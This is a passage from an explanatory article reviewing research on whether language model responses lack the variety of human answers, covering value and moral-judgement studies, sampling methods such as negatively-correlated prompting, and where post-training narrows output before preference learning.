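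None of this means the original similarity scores were wrong. The 15 models the critics tested, most of them newer, had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across the critics' 12 topics, in line with the earlier report. By this measure, the newer models have not become more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that model responses are diverse, and they leave open whether the Hivemind is real.

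Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. They posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, and its abstract still reports a "pronounced" effect. Their list of limitations already covers part of the critique. They concede that embeddings may miss some creative variation, that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that they did not identify what causes the models to converge.

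### What people would have written

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that chose it would reflect human expression faithfully if 85% of people also chose it, but would be far narrower than the people it learned from if only 20% did. The similarity scores would be the same in both cases. Even word-for-word matches between two models, the most striking examples in the original study, are ambiguous for this reason, since people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" will often give the same answer too.

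Jiang and colleagues worry that people who rely on models will take in a narrower range of ideas and come to think and write more alike. That would require model output to be less varied than the human writing it displaces. To establish this, researchers need to compare models' answers with human answers, not only with each other.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect the missing answers themselves in a small pilot, in which online workers responded to three prompts. They discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Using these submissions would have meant comparing models with models, and the supposed human baseline would have looked far too uniform. The researchers recommend attention checks and a way to verify the source of each text. Writing from before chatbots became common would avoid the problem, but it is only usable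 where it answers the same prompts.

Researchers in other fields do have human texts for comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used prompts and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. They compared the human stories with those of ten models, using human judgements of narrative similarity and three automatic methods. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The newest models in particular converged on a generic plot that resembles individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of the human collection.

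*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a similar gap for mathematics problems and feedback on student essays. Mathematics problems written by six models had 41 to 112% higher embedding similarity than human-written ones. For essay feedback, similarity was 27 to 50% higher among the models' texts, and 48 to 59% higher once the researchers masked superficial variation. Corrections made up 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the human ones. The doubts about embeddings don't apply to this last comparison, which counts comments by what they do.

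These results make it less likely that open-ended responses converge only because they answer the same prompt, but they don't settle the matter for Infinity-Chat, whose prompts are different. A collection of human stories has many authors, so it is fairer to compare it with responses from a mix of models than with repeated answers from one. Writers on a public forum can also read the stories already posted and may deliberately try something else, which a model that answers each time from scratch can't do.

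### Which objections apply to studies of values

Schaeffer and colleagues do not discuss the five-country study by Zhang and colleagues, and their objection to similarity thresholds does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues classified the values in each response and did not measure how similar two texts are.

The missing human baseline is also less of a problem there, because 15,000 people chose among replies to the same prompts that the models answered. Since these people didn't write replies themselves, the study can't establish that models are narrower than human writers. That hardly matters for preference data, because a grieving user who wanted a religious reply would still miss it even if nearly everyone would have written something secular.

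The study by Zhang and colleagues also needs a suitable reference level. Its judge compared each model response with a reply written to balance two values. The judge might rate a plain factual answer to "Who were the Normans?" as more secular than the balanced reply, no matter who wrote the answer. Some of the models' lean could then come from the prompts, just as some of the similarity in the Hivemind study comes from responses sharing a topic. Zhang and colleagues could test this by having people answer the same prompts and giving their answers to the same judge.

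Using a language model as judge also needs some care. Schaeffer and colleagues reject models as raters of similarity because models tend to favour text that resembles their own, but they accept labels that a reader can check against the text, such as what a metaphor compares time to. When a second instance of Claude labelled 100 responses from each pool without seeing the first labels, its label for the main image matched the first for all 100 of the critics' responses and 96 of the original ones. It is harder to identify which values a reply leans towards, as the judge's errors in the five-country study suggest.

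The long tail of metaphors points to a weakness in using averages. Each model's position on the value map is an average over many prompts. Suppose one model gives a traditional reply 20% of the time on every prompt, while another always does so on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others. If all their other replies are secular, both average 80% secular and sit at the same place on the map. With four independent replies per prompt, the first model would include a traditional reply in $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%, of its candidate sets, and the second in only 20%. To tell the models apart, researchers have to count the candidate sets that include a traditional reply.

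## Whether the gap appears in moral judgements

The five-country study by Zhang and colleagues used everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, which rarely call for a moral verdict. Researchers have also compared models' judgements with people's on moral questions, including some from online forums, where people ask, for example, whether they treated a relative badly. These forums hold many thousands of human answers to such questions. In some of this research, people also wrote down their reasons, which provides the human text that the Hivemind study lacked.

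### Verdicts when people agree and when they split

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and a reason. Models' training data probably includes much of this forum. To make it harder for models to rely on memorized posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral terms. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as one. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each.

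The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma exactly as many times as people had judged it. If 32 people had replied, the model gave 32 separate verdicts, each with a reason. Equal numbers matter because a larger sample turns up more rare answers, whoever gives them. For dilemma $i$, the gap between people and a model is

$$\Delta_i = |P_i^{human} - P_i^{model}|$$

where each $P$ is the share of verdicts that call the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people and 95% of the model's verdicts find it acceptable, the gap is 0.35.

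Averaged over all dilemmas, the gap was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and larger for the others. It was small where at least 90% of people agreed, and grew as people disagreed more. On the most evenly split dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li et al., 2025) tested five models on 847 posts from the same forum and also found them too lenient.

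A model can produce this pattern without registering any disagreement. If a share $c$ of people hold the majority view and the model always gives the majority's verdict, the gap is $1 - c$. That is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The 1,618 dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five bands of consensus, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. Taking the middle of each band, a model that always sided with the majority would have an average gap of

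$$\frac{0.45 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05}{5} = 0.25$$

which is what OpenAI's models scored. A model that gave each verdict half the time would also average about 0.25, but it would do best where people split and worst where they agree. The average therefore reveals little by itself. It is the trend across the bands that shows models following the majority.

Chance also accounts for part of the gap on divided dilemmas. Two random samples of 32 people from the same evenly split population would differ by about 0.10 on average, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. The gap of 0.34 is well above that level but below the score of about 0.5 that a model would get if it never varied its verdict, so the models varied their verdicts somewhat.

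Russo and colleagues also tried a panel that took its verdicts on each dilemma from all ten models instead of one. The panel's average gap was 0.22, only slightly better than 0.25, and OpenAI's o1 alone had a gap of 0.23 in the paper's detailed results. A developer who already uses the best single model would gain almost nothing from the panel. But the panel also included much weaker models, and the ten individual gaps average 0.29. If all ten models had missed the human share in the same direction on every dilemma, the panel's gap would also have been about 0.29. Some of their errors must have cancelled out, so the models did not always agree.

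### The same leading values with a thinner tail

Russo and colleagues compared the reasons by running them through Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that identifies the values a text invokes. It produced 3,783 different expressions, which the researchers grouped into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. Autonomy came first on both lists, but it made up 22.3% of the value mentions in the models' reasons and 5.5% of those in people's. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions in the models' reasons and 35.2% in people's.

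An invented example with eight values shows how two groups can share their leading values and still differ in variety:

| Value | Share of model mentions | Share of human mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 40% | 20% |
| Care | 30% | 16% |
| Honesty | 20% | 14% |
| Each of five other values | 2% | 10% |

The top three values are in the same order for the model and for people, but they make up 90% of the model's mentions and 50% of people's. Normalized entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common, is 0.69 for the model and 0.98 for people. If each of four responses in a candidate set names one value at random from these shares, any given value outside the top three has an 8% chance of appearing among the model's responses and a 34% chance among the human ones.

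In the real data, the mean normalized entropy was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. This gap is less dramatic than the one between 81.6% and 35.2% because those top-ten shares pool the reasons from all dilemmas, while the mean entropy is an average of values calculated for each dilemma separately. Even people use only some of the 60 values when they judge a single story about a wedding invitation. If the normalization uses all 60 values, an entropy of $H$ is equivalent to $60^H$ equally common values, which gives about ten for people and just under seven for models. The figures for single dilemmas are the better guide to preference data, since an annotator compares responses to one prompt. They show a moderate loss of variety, which was larger on the dilemmas that divided people.

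### How much of the difference comes from the method

As Russo and colleagues acknowledge, the forum's users are not a representative sample of any population. They spend time online and like to comment on strangers' lives. This is a less serious problem for comparing variety than for estimating how many people hold a given view, because the wider public presumably holds views that the forum lacks. Differences in age and gender do not seem to explain the gap in verdicts either. When the researchers told models to answer as forum users of particular ages and genders, the models matched the forum no better than the best models did without such instructions.

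The results also can't show that a model is narrower than an individual person, because they compare about 32 people per dilemma with one model answering 32 times. That is still the right comparison for preference data, because a developer who uses temperature sampling fills a candidate set by asking one model repeatedly, and the set has to serve many people.

The people had read the original posts, while the models saw shortened retellings that may have left out morally relevant details. The basic prompt also asked the model to act as an "impartial moral evaluator" and to explain itself concisely, whereas forum users can write at length and take sides. Both differences could lead models to mention fewer values.

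A language model extracted the values, which raises a further doubt. If it tends to find stray values in informal human comments, it would make the human tail look longer than it is. Human annotators had validated the extractor in earlier work. Five annotators also revised the 60 groups by hand, but the automatic grouping they started from was weak. Its silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups are separated on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.09 at best.

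In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose their reasons from the same fixed list, so the reasons did not have to be extracted. They took 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, and had three people judge each one. On 100 of the scenarios, anyone who judged an action wrong also selected one or more of ten principles, such as harm, promise-keeping or respect. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "harm and justice" and "harm and respect" share one of three principles, so their overlap is 0.33.

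On these 100 scenarios, the average overlap in reasons was 0.687 among three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and 0.420 among people. Levels of agreement on the verdict were much closer over all 500 scenarios, at 0.912 for the models and 0.881 for people. The models thus had more similar reasons than people did, even though the reasons didn't have to be inferred from free text. The result doesn't extend to every model or question. When four smaller open models chose a reason for their judgements about justice, pairs of models agreed 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The human data also come from only five annotators, who can't represent the public.

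Carelessness could still explain part of people's wider spread. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Personal characteristics such as education and experience of online abuse predicted the ratings, but accounted for only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when combinations of characteristics were included. Much of the variance came from differences between the requests, which limits how high these percentages could be. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but it is unclear from these results how much of the rest reflects stable personal views.

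### Near the average person, outside the human range

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, studied choices between actions. They took 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on work, money, education, relationships or ethics, and turned each into five multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, which express different values from Schwartz's ten basic values. In one scenario, a mother learns that her ex-partner will take their son to meet his new girlfriend without consulting her. Her options include insisting on being consulted in future and focusing on the boy's enjoyment of the day. GPT-4o and a model from Alibaba wrote the options, and experts correctly picked the option that matched a given value 91.3% of the time.

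Ten models, five American and five Chinese, and 55 people born in the United States answered the questions. Of the people, 47 passed the attention checks. Huang and colleagues counted how often each participant chose each value, which gave a profile of ten numbers, and correlated the profiles. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

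Part of this contrast comes from the amount of data behind each profile. Nine of the models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 107, drawn at random. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the true shares across the ten values and $\varepsilon^2$ the variance due to sampling. Two participants with identical values would then have measured profiles that correlate at roughly

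$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

For a value that a person chooses 10% of the time, 107 answers give an $\varepsilon$ of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/107}$, or about 0.029. If $\sigma$ were 0.04, the correlation between two people with identical values would be only about 0.66, while that between two identical models would exceed 0.99. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time. Sampling noise of this size could hardly produce a correlation of −0.79, so people do differ, but the study exaggerates how much more they differ than models do.

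The profiles, like positions on the value map, are averages over many prompts, so a correlation near 1 doesn't show that the models would give the same advice to the mother in the example.

Huang and colleagues averaged the profiles of all the people and, separately, of all the models. The two averages correlated at 0.99 on the scenarios and 0.91 on a standard values questionnaire, so models seem to rank values in much the same order as the average person. But correlation doesn't measure how strongly a profile favours its leading values. The two columns in the invented table above also correlate at 0.99, although one gives each tail value five times as much weight. In the study, models gave higher absolute scores than people. On a two-dimensional map of all the profiles, the models formed two compact clusters, while people spread over a broad region.

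*Do LLMs Have Values?*, released in September 2026, used a distance that does take strength into account. It asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey in each of 625 situations, which varied things like economic pressure and social hierarchy. It then converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 survey respondents. With a single value, the squared distance between a model and a group of people would be

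$$W^2 = (\mu_m - \mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_m - \sigma_h)^2$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\mu_h$ are the average scores and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviations. If a model averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared distance is 0.26. The difference in averages contributes 0.25 of that.

Most models differed more from the country most similar to them than any two countries differed from each other. The difference in averages accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance, so most of the gap comes from models' average judgements rather than their lack of variety. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.99, since a model can rank values in the same order as people and still hold the top ones far more strongly. More varied answers would therefore not improve a candidate set if they all differed from people's judgements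 in the same direction.

The evidence on variety itself is less clear. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across situations than people within any single country varied from one another. The method may make models look more uniform than they are, because the formula for their scores weights each possible answer by its probability, which smooths out the randomness of individual answers. Each person's scores rest on one set of answers, including any careless ones. But the method may also make models look more varied, because they were given 625 different situations that could change their answers, while people answered without any such prompting.

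A model's survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what it would recommend. Huang and colleagues found that profiles from the values questionnaire correlated only weakly with profiles from the scenarios, at about 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

### Narrow models that disagree with one another

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, tested smaller decisions that involve values without mentioning them. In August and September 2024, they gave 30 tasks to 100 crowdworkers in the United States and 100 times each to six models: two versions of GPT, two of Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the tasks. At least some models differed significantly from one another on 27 tasks, and all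 six differed from one another on seven.

| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50 instead of a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the other five at most 5% |
| Pay $2.50 more for a battery from a shop that doesn't sell customer data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Take the most eco-friendly of four flights, at a higher price | 28% | Two about 50%, the other four 0–17% |
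| Recommend English as the next language for a Spanish speaker | 56% | All six 0% |

On the fruit basket question, each model varied little from one attempt to the next, but the models disagreed with one another. Claude always chose the market, and the other five almost always chose the chain store. If a share $p$ of answers choose the market, the chance that two random answers differ is $2p(1-p)$. This is about 0.36 for two people and zero for two answers from Claude. For two answers drawn from a pool in which one model always picks the market and five never do, it is about 0.28, which is much closer to the human figure. On the battery, the chance is 0.42 for people but zero for the models, whether the answers come from one model or from all six.

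A developer who draws four answers from one model will thus get almost no variety on either question. Taking one answer each from four of the six models, chosen at random, would include both ways of buying fruit whenever Claude is among the four, which happens two-thirds of the time. No mixture of these models would produce the cheaper battery, which 30% of people chose, because mixing adds variety only where the models favour different answers.

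Some of the reported differences are small or may have little to do with values. When calculating a restaurant bill, Gemini added an average tip of 18.9% and people 19.1%, but the two sets of tips still differed significantly in a statistical test. On multiple-choice tasks, all six models changed their answers substantially when Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options. Part of the disagreement over shopping and flights could therefore reflect the models' preference for options in certain positions. However, no order brought the models' answers close to the human ones, and most of the 30 tasks had no ordered options.

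These disagreements don't contradict the near-perfect correlations between models in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Models can favour privacy or tradition equally often over thousands of decisions and still disagree on a single decision, such as one about a fruit basket. The two studies also tested different models, and those given the everyday tasks were generally older.

Other recent work also finds that models share some leanings but differ in others. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to rate short descriptions of wrongdoing. On average, they judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity less severely. But only the models from Meta and xAI rated breaches of social norms at least as severely as people did, while all the others scored them at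 about zero. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changed the circumstances of moral scenarios in three ways and found no common pattern in the models' responses. Several models' judgements shifted much as people's did for one kind of change but very differently for another.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* reports a similar split between variation within models and variation between them. In its main table, the average dispersion within a model was lower for open models (0.110) than for closed ones (0.159), but the open models were more scattered across human types. These dispersion figures are only a rough indication because they come from a two-dimensional projection that can distort distances.

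Models that reach different verdicts may still defend them in much the same way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' moral explanations on a six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the explanations, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. Some models gave explanations at these stages but chose actions more typical of lower ones. A set of candidate replies from several models could therefore contain opposite verdicts but none of the reasoning most people use.

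## Whether the missing values can be drawn out of the same models

A model that never offers a religious reply may be unable to write one, or it may write one only when prompted. In the second case, a developer can improve the candidate sets by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about other values but don't express them by default.

To measure that default, they sampled sets of four responses at a temperature of one to the everyday prompts from their survey. Averaged across models, 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response and 30% contained at least one survival response. If the rates were the same for every prompt and model, about 4% of individual responses would be traditional ($1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$) and 8 to 9% would express survival values.

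### Why more randomness does not reliably help

Zhang and colleagues also tried temperatures below one and found no steady relationship between temperature and coverage. Temperature acts on the choice of words, and one attitude can take many wordings. Suppose a model has 91 possible replies to the grieving user: a religious one with a probability of 10% and 90 secular ones with 1% each. If temperature acted on whole replies, which simplifies the real token-by-token process, the share of religious replies would be

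$$\frac{0.1^{1/T}}{0.1^{1/T} + 90 \times 0.01^{1/T}}$$

The religious reply appears 53% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 10% at one and 3% at two. It becomes rarer because raising the temperature shifts probability to the many secular wordings. If there were instead one common secular reply and many rare religious ones, raising the temperature would make religious replies more frequent.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public copy from each stage of training. They found that responses became more varied in wording but less varied in content during post-training. On prompts for short stories, a measure of varied words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in a fully post-trained one, while the average distance between the responses' embeddings (one minus their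 cosine similarity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Nair and Wang (2025) studied values directly in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*. They gave everyday moral dilemmas to small models from five families, before and after post-training, and asked for ten arguments, starting with those for the values the model favoured most. They sampled ten such answers from each model at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the order in which the values appeared. The orders generally agreed more after post-training, so random sampling changed the ranking of values less in post-trained models, the kind developers use to write candidate sets.

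### Asking for four responses at once

Negatively-correlated sampling produces a whole candidate set in one go. The prompt asks for four responses "that represent diverse values", separated by a marker, and names no particular value. When the model writes its second response, the first is already part of the text it is continuing, so it can avoid repeating it. In temperature sampling, the probability of a set is the product of four separate probabilities, $P(r_1)P(r_2)P(r_3)P(r_4)$. With $d$ as the request for diverse values, it now becomes

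$$P(r_1 \mid d)\,P(r_2 \mid d, r_1)\,P(r_3 \mid d, r_1, r_2)\,P(r_4 \mid d, r_1, r_2, r_3)$$

With this method, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values did not fall. To reach the same coverage by temperature sampling, a developer would need at least nine responses per prompt for survival values and at least 23 for traditional values, which is more than an annotator would want to read. If the rates differ between prompts, the developer would need even more.

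Negative correlation alone cannot explain a gain of this size. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's responses to some prompt is traditional. Four independent draws include at least one traditional response with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. If the model wrote traditional responses as often but never put two in the same set, coverage would be $4p$, up to a maximum of 100%. That is at most 1.46 times the coverage from independent draws, so spreading the same responses more evenly could raise coverage of 15% to no more than 22%, and coverage of 30% to no more than 44%. The request must therefore also make the models write traditional and survival responses more often.

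Errors by the judge model could account for some of the increase. If the judge misclassified one secular reply in five as traditional, measured coverage would be $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, even for a model that never wrote a traditional reply. Coverage was only 15% under temperature sampling, so the judge rarely makes this mistake with default replies. But replies written to be diverse may be closer to the balanced reply the judge compares them with, which would make them harder to classify.

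The paper's appendix prints sets of both kinds for the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In paraphrase, Llama 3.3 70B wrote:

| Four independent responses | Four responses with diverse values |
|---|---|
| Jokes that procrastination is its specialty, then offers motivation or a distraction | Agrees to help the user procrastinate and suggests talking about TV, films or a hobby |
| Calls procrastination a productivity killer but promises to ease the guilt, then offers to discuss the task or something else | Announces that it values productivity, asks about the task and offers to break it into steps |
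| Repeats the joke about its specialty and makes a similar offer | Suggests that the user may need rest and proposes mindfulness or meditation |
| Calls procrastination a great excuse to chat and makes a similar offer | Tells the user not to worry about being productive and asks about the most spontaneous thing they have done |

An annotator who wants a push to get back to work will find one only in the right-hand column. The method works better for some models than for others. Given the same request, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B still welcomed the chat in all four responses, which differed mainly in how they justified the break.

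The responses in Llama's set differ over work and rest, which don't closely match either Inglehart-Welzel dimension. Zhang and colleagues find some reassurance in such examples that the method adds variety beyond the two dimensions they measured. They still call this positive result weaker than their negative one. Ordinary sampling is inadequate if it misses even two broad dimensions, but a good replacement should also capture many other kinds of preference.

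### Whether the remedy has to come from training

Researchers disagree about whether developers can restore variety without retraining a model. Jiang and colleagues tested min-p decoding, a sampling method that, at the setting they used, discards every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. The cutoff is 5% when the top token has a probability of 50%, but only 0.4% when the top token has 4%, so more alternatives remain when probability is spread across many tokens. They combined this method with a temperature of two. Extreme repetition became less common, but most pairs of responses still exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold.

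Schaeffer and colleagues quote the Hivemind paper as concluding from this that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The Hivemind paper's current version is more cautious, presenting training as one part of a broader approach. It argues that with sampling methods alone, users would have to choose and configure the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues reject the stronger conclusion because the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and because the Hivemind study didn't show that any change to training would work better. They also doubt that min-p ever increased diversity. Its inventors had supported it with human ratings, but a reanalysis found that they had left out a third of the scores and that the full data show no advantage in quality or diversity. The reanalysis found no advantage in the inventors' second human evaluation either.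 Schaeffer and two co-authors did the reanalysis in 2025, so it is not an independent check. Their objection to the stronger conclusion holds whether or not min-p increases diversity.

They then gave their 15 models five rewordings, all chosen in advance, of the plain request for a metaphor on each of the 12 topics. One asked for creativity, one for a memorable metaphor without clichés, and one for inspiration from an unexpected domain. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and the fifth told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. Each rewording produced more diverse metaphors than the plain request in about 80 to 92% of 108 comparisons, which covered all the topics and three measures of diversity.

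The poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models' responses together. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones. The average responses of different models moved apart much less, and did not move apart at all on one of the three measures. Rewording the prompt therefore mainly makes each model less repetitive and does little to make the models differ from one another.

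The rewordings did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. A language model labelled each response with one core idea, and the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain request and at most 3.99 for the rewordings. The smallest p-value for this change was 0.39. A sign test, which counts only how many topics moved in each direction, gives that value when eight of 12 topics move the same way, and ten of 12 would have to do so for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the test covered all 12 topics, it could easily have missed a modest gain.

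The most common idea's share of the responses that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. However, the labeller could not assign an idea to 39 to 45% of the reworded responses, compared with 20% before, so some of the new variety may be vague or confused writing. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the quality of the responses fell.

The rewordings were requests for originality, which doesn't necessarily bring in other values. For example, a startling metaphor about loss can be just as secular as a trite one. A developer who wants a particular kind of variety probably has to request it specifically, as in the request for diverse values.

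Verbalized sampling is a related method that doesn't specify the kind of variety wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as asking the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Writing a list moves the model away from the joke it would most often give, and drawing by the stated probabilities can give rare answers a chance of being picked. Schaeffer and colleagues cite verbalized sampling as earlier evidence that prompts can raise measured diversity, but they also cite a benchmark on which a general instruction to be novel hardly helped.

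The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists verbalized sampling, a prompting method, alongside methods that change training, such as Spectrum Tuning and DivPO. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid outputs, while DivPO keeps rare but high-quality responses when selecting the data for preference training. A developer can combine these methods with a better prompt by using the prompt to generate candidate sets and one of the methods to train on them.

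### Where in training the variety falls

One possible cause of the narrowing is the taste of annotators. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour responses that the pretrained model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This is known as typicality bias. In a simple model of it, annotators' ratings include a bonus of $\alpha$ times the logarithm of a response's probability $p$ in the pretrained model. Training then maximizes the ratings, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the pretrained model. Among equally good responses, the new probabilities are proportional to

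$$p^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, an 80/20 split between two equally good kinds of reply becomes about 94/6. More data doesn't help, because annotators really do have this preference.

Karouzos and colleagues show that variety can fall before any preference training. They compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by generating 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks. The Think models began with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning from just two other models. The Instruct models started from that fine-tuned model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. A third type went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows how much the average embedding distance between responses changed at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance.

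| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. Fine-tuning on broader data restored about 40% of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed. The stage where variety falls therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the method, although the two versions differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. A developer who takes preference data from an already narrow model may reduce variety further at the next stage.

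The third type shows why developers don't skip the stages that reduce variety. It kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety on short stories, but a judge model preferred its stories only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety, and the judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of the same comparisons.

One of the tasks used prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset built from conversations about values and controversial topics. Think's variety fell by 78% on this task, one of its largest losses. Yet a separate classifier found that Think's responses still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing several points of view or just incoherent. Either way, responses with similar embeddings did not necessarily take the same position.

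They conclude that developers cannot solve the problem "at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model. Their main test was making Think answer without its usual reasoning, which didn't restore variety. They did not ask it for several different answers at once, so the result does not contradict the gains from negatively-correlated sampling. The models Zhang and colleagues prompted for diverse values had also gone through post-training, but still produced many more traditional responses on request. Post-training had evidently made these values rare in ordinary samples without removing them from the models.

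*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that responses can be less or more varied than the human or other target text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

### Whether requested values sound like the people who hold them

For coverage, a reply counts as traditional if the judge finds it more traditional than the balanced one, so a caricature would pass easily. If the "religious" reply to the grieving user is a string of pious clichés, a believer may well prefer a warm secular reply.

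For preference data, such a caricature can be worse than no religious reply at all. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators would like a religious reply, but the one offered is so clumsy that 15 of them choose a secular one instead. The dataset then records that those 15 rejected a religious reply, and a model trained on it will learn that they prefer secular ones. If all the replies had been secular, the data would have contained no information about religion, true or false.

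Llama's set in the table above gives some reason for concern. Its second response opens with "As someone who values productivity", which few people would say to a friend who wanted to chat.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, asked models to answer as members of various demographic groups. They then used embeddings to compare each answer with the closest text that members of the group had written about themselves and the closest text that outsiders had written when imitating them. For many groups, including non-binary people, Generation Z and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations.

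They suggest this happens because outsiders write much of the text about certain groups. White people, for example, seldom mention their own race, so explicit references to it often come from others. It is unclear how far this explanation applies to values. Religious people write a great deal about their faith, in sermons, prayers and advice columns, so models have plenty of first-hand material. People who put economic security first may be more like the groups in the study, because they rarely describe themselves as holding survival values. Embeddings are also a rough tool for judging whether a text sounds authentic.

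*CoMPosT* (2023), an earlier paper on simulated groups, advises researchers to test for caricature in each new setting and warns that they may themselves rely on stereotypes about groups they don't belong to. A development team with no religious members may not notice that the religious replies in its candidate sets sound wrong.

The study by Nair and Wang offers indirect evidence about how well models argue for values they don't favour. If models caricature these values with stock phrases, their arguments should be vague or repetitive. GPT-4o rated how specific each argument was by counting its levels of supporting detail, and the researchers measured repetition by how far a standard compression program could shrink all the arguments for a given value. Arguments for less favoured values were more specific on average, which is evidence against caricature, but they were also more repetitive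 across dilemmas, which is consistent with it. The repetition could also occur because a model brings up these values in a narrower range of situations.

In the survey of 15,000 people, Llama wrote the traditional, survival and other value-laden options on request. On average, each requested reply drew about 13 to 22% of choices, depending on the country, so these replies appealed to some people, but less often than the default. Many people may have liked the default's values or style, or the requested replies may have sounded forced. The researchers also picked these replies by hand. A developer who uses negatively-correlated sampling for thousands of prompts has no such filter unless people check the results.

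The replies that people wrote themselves in Zhang and colleagues' exploratory round could help settle the question. Researchers could ask a model for replies that express the same values, then have people who hold those values choose between the human and model replies without knowing which is which.

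## What uniform candidate sets do to preference learning

If the candidate sets contain no religious replies, the preference data cannot show who would have wanted one. This follows from the statistical model behind most preference training.

### Why the data cannot reveal a missing preference

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how likely a person is to choose one response over another. Each response $a$ has a list of features $x_a$, such as its warmth and its religious content, and the person attaches a weight to each feature. With the weights collected in a list $w$, the reward of a response is the weighted sum $w \cdot x_a$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

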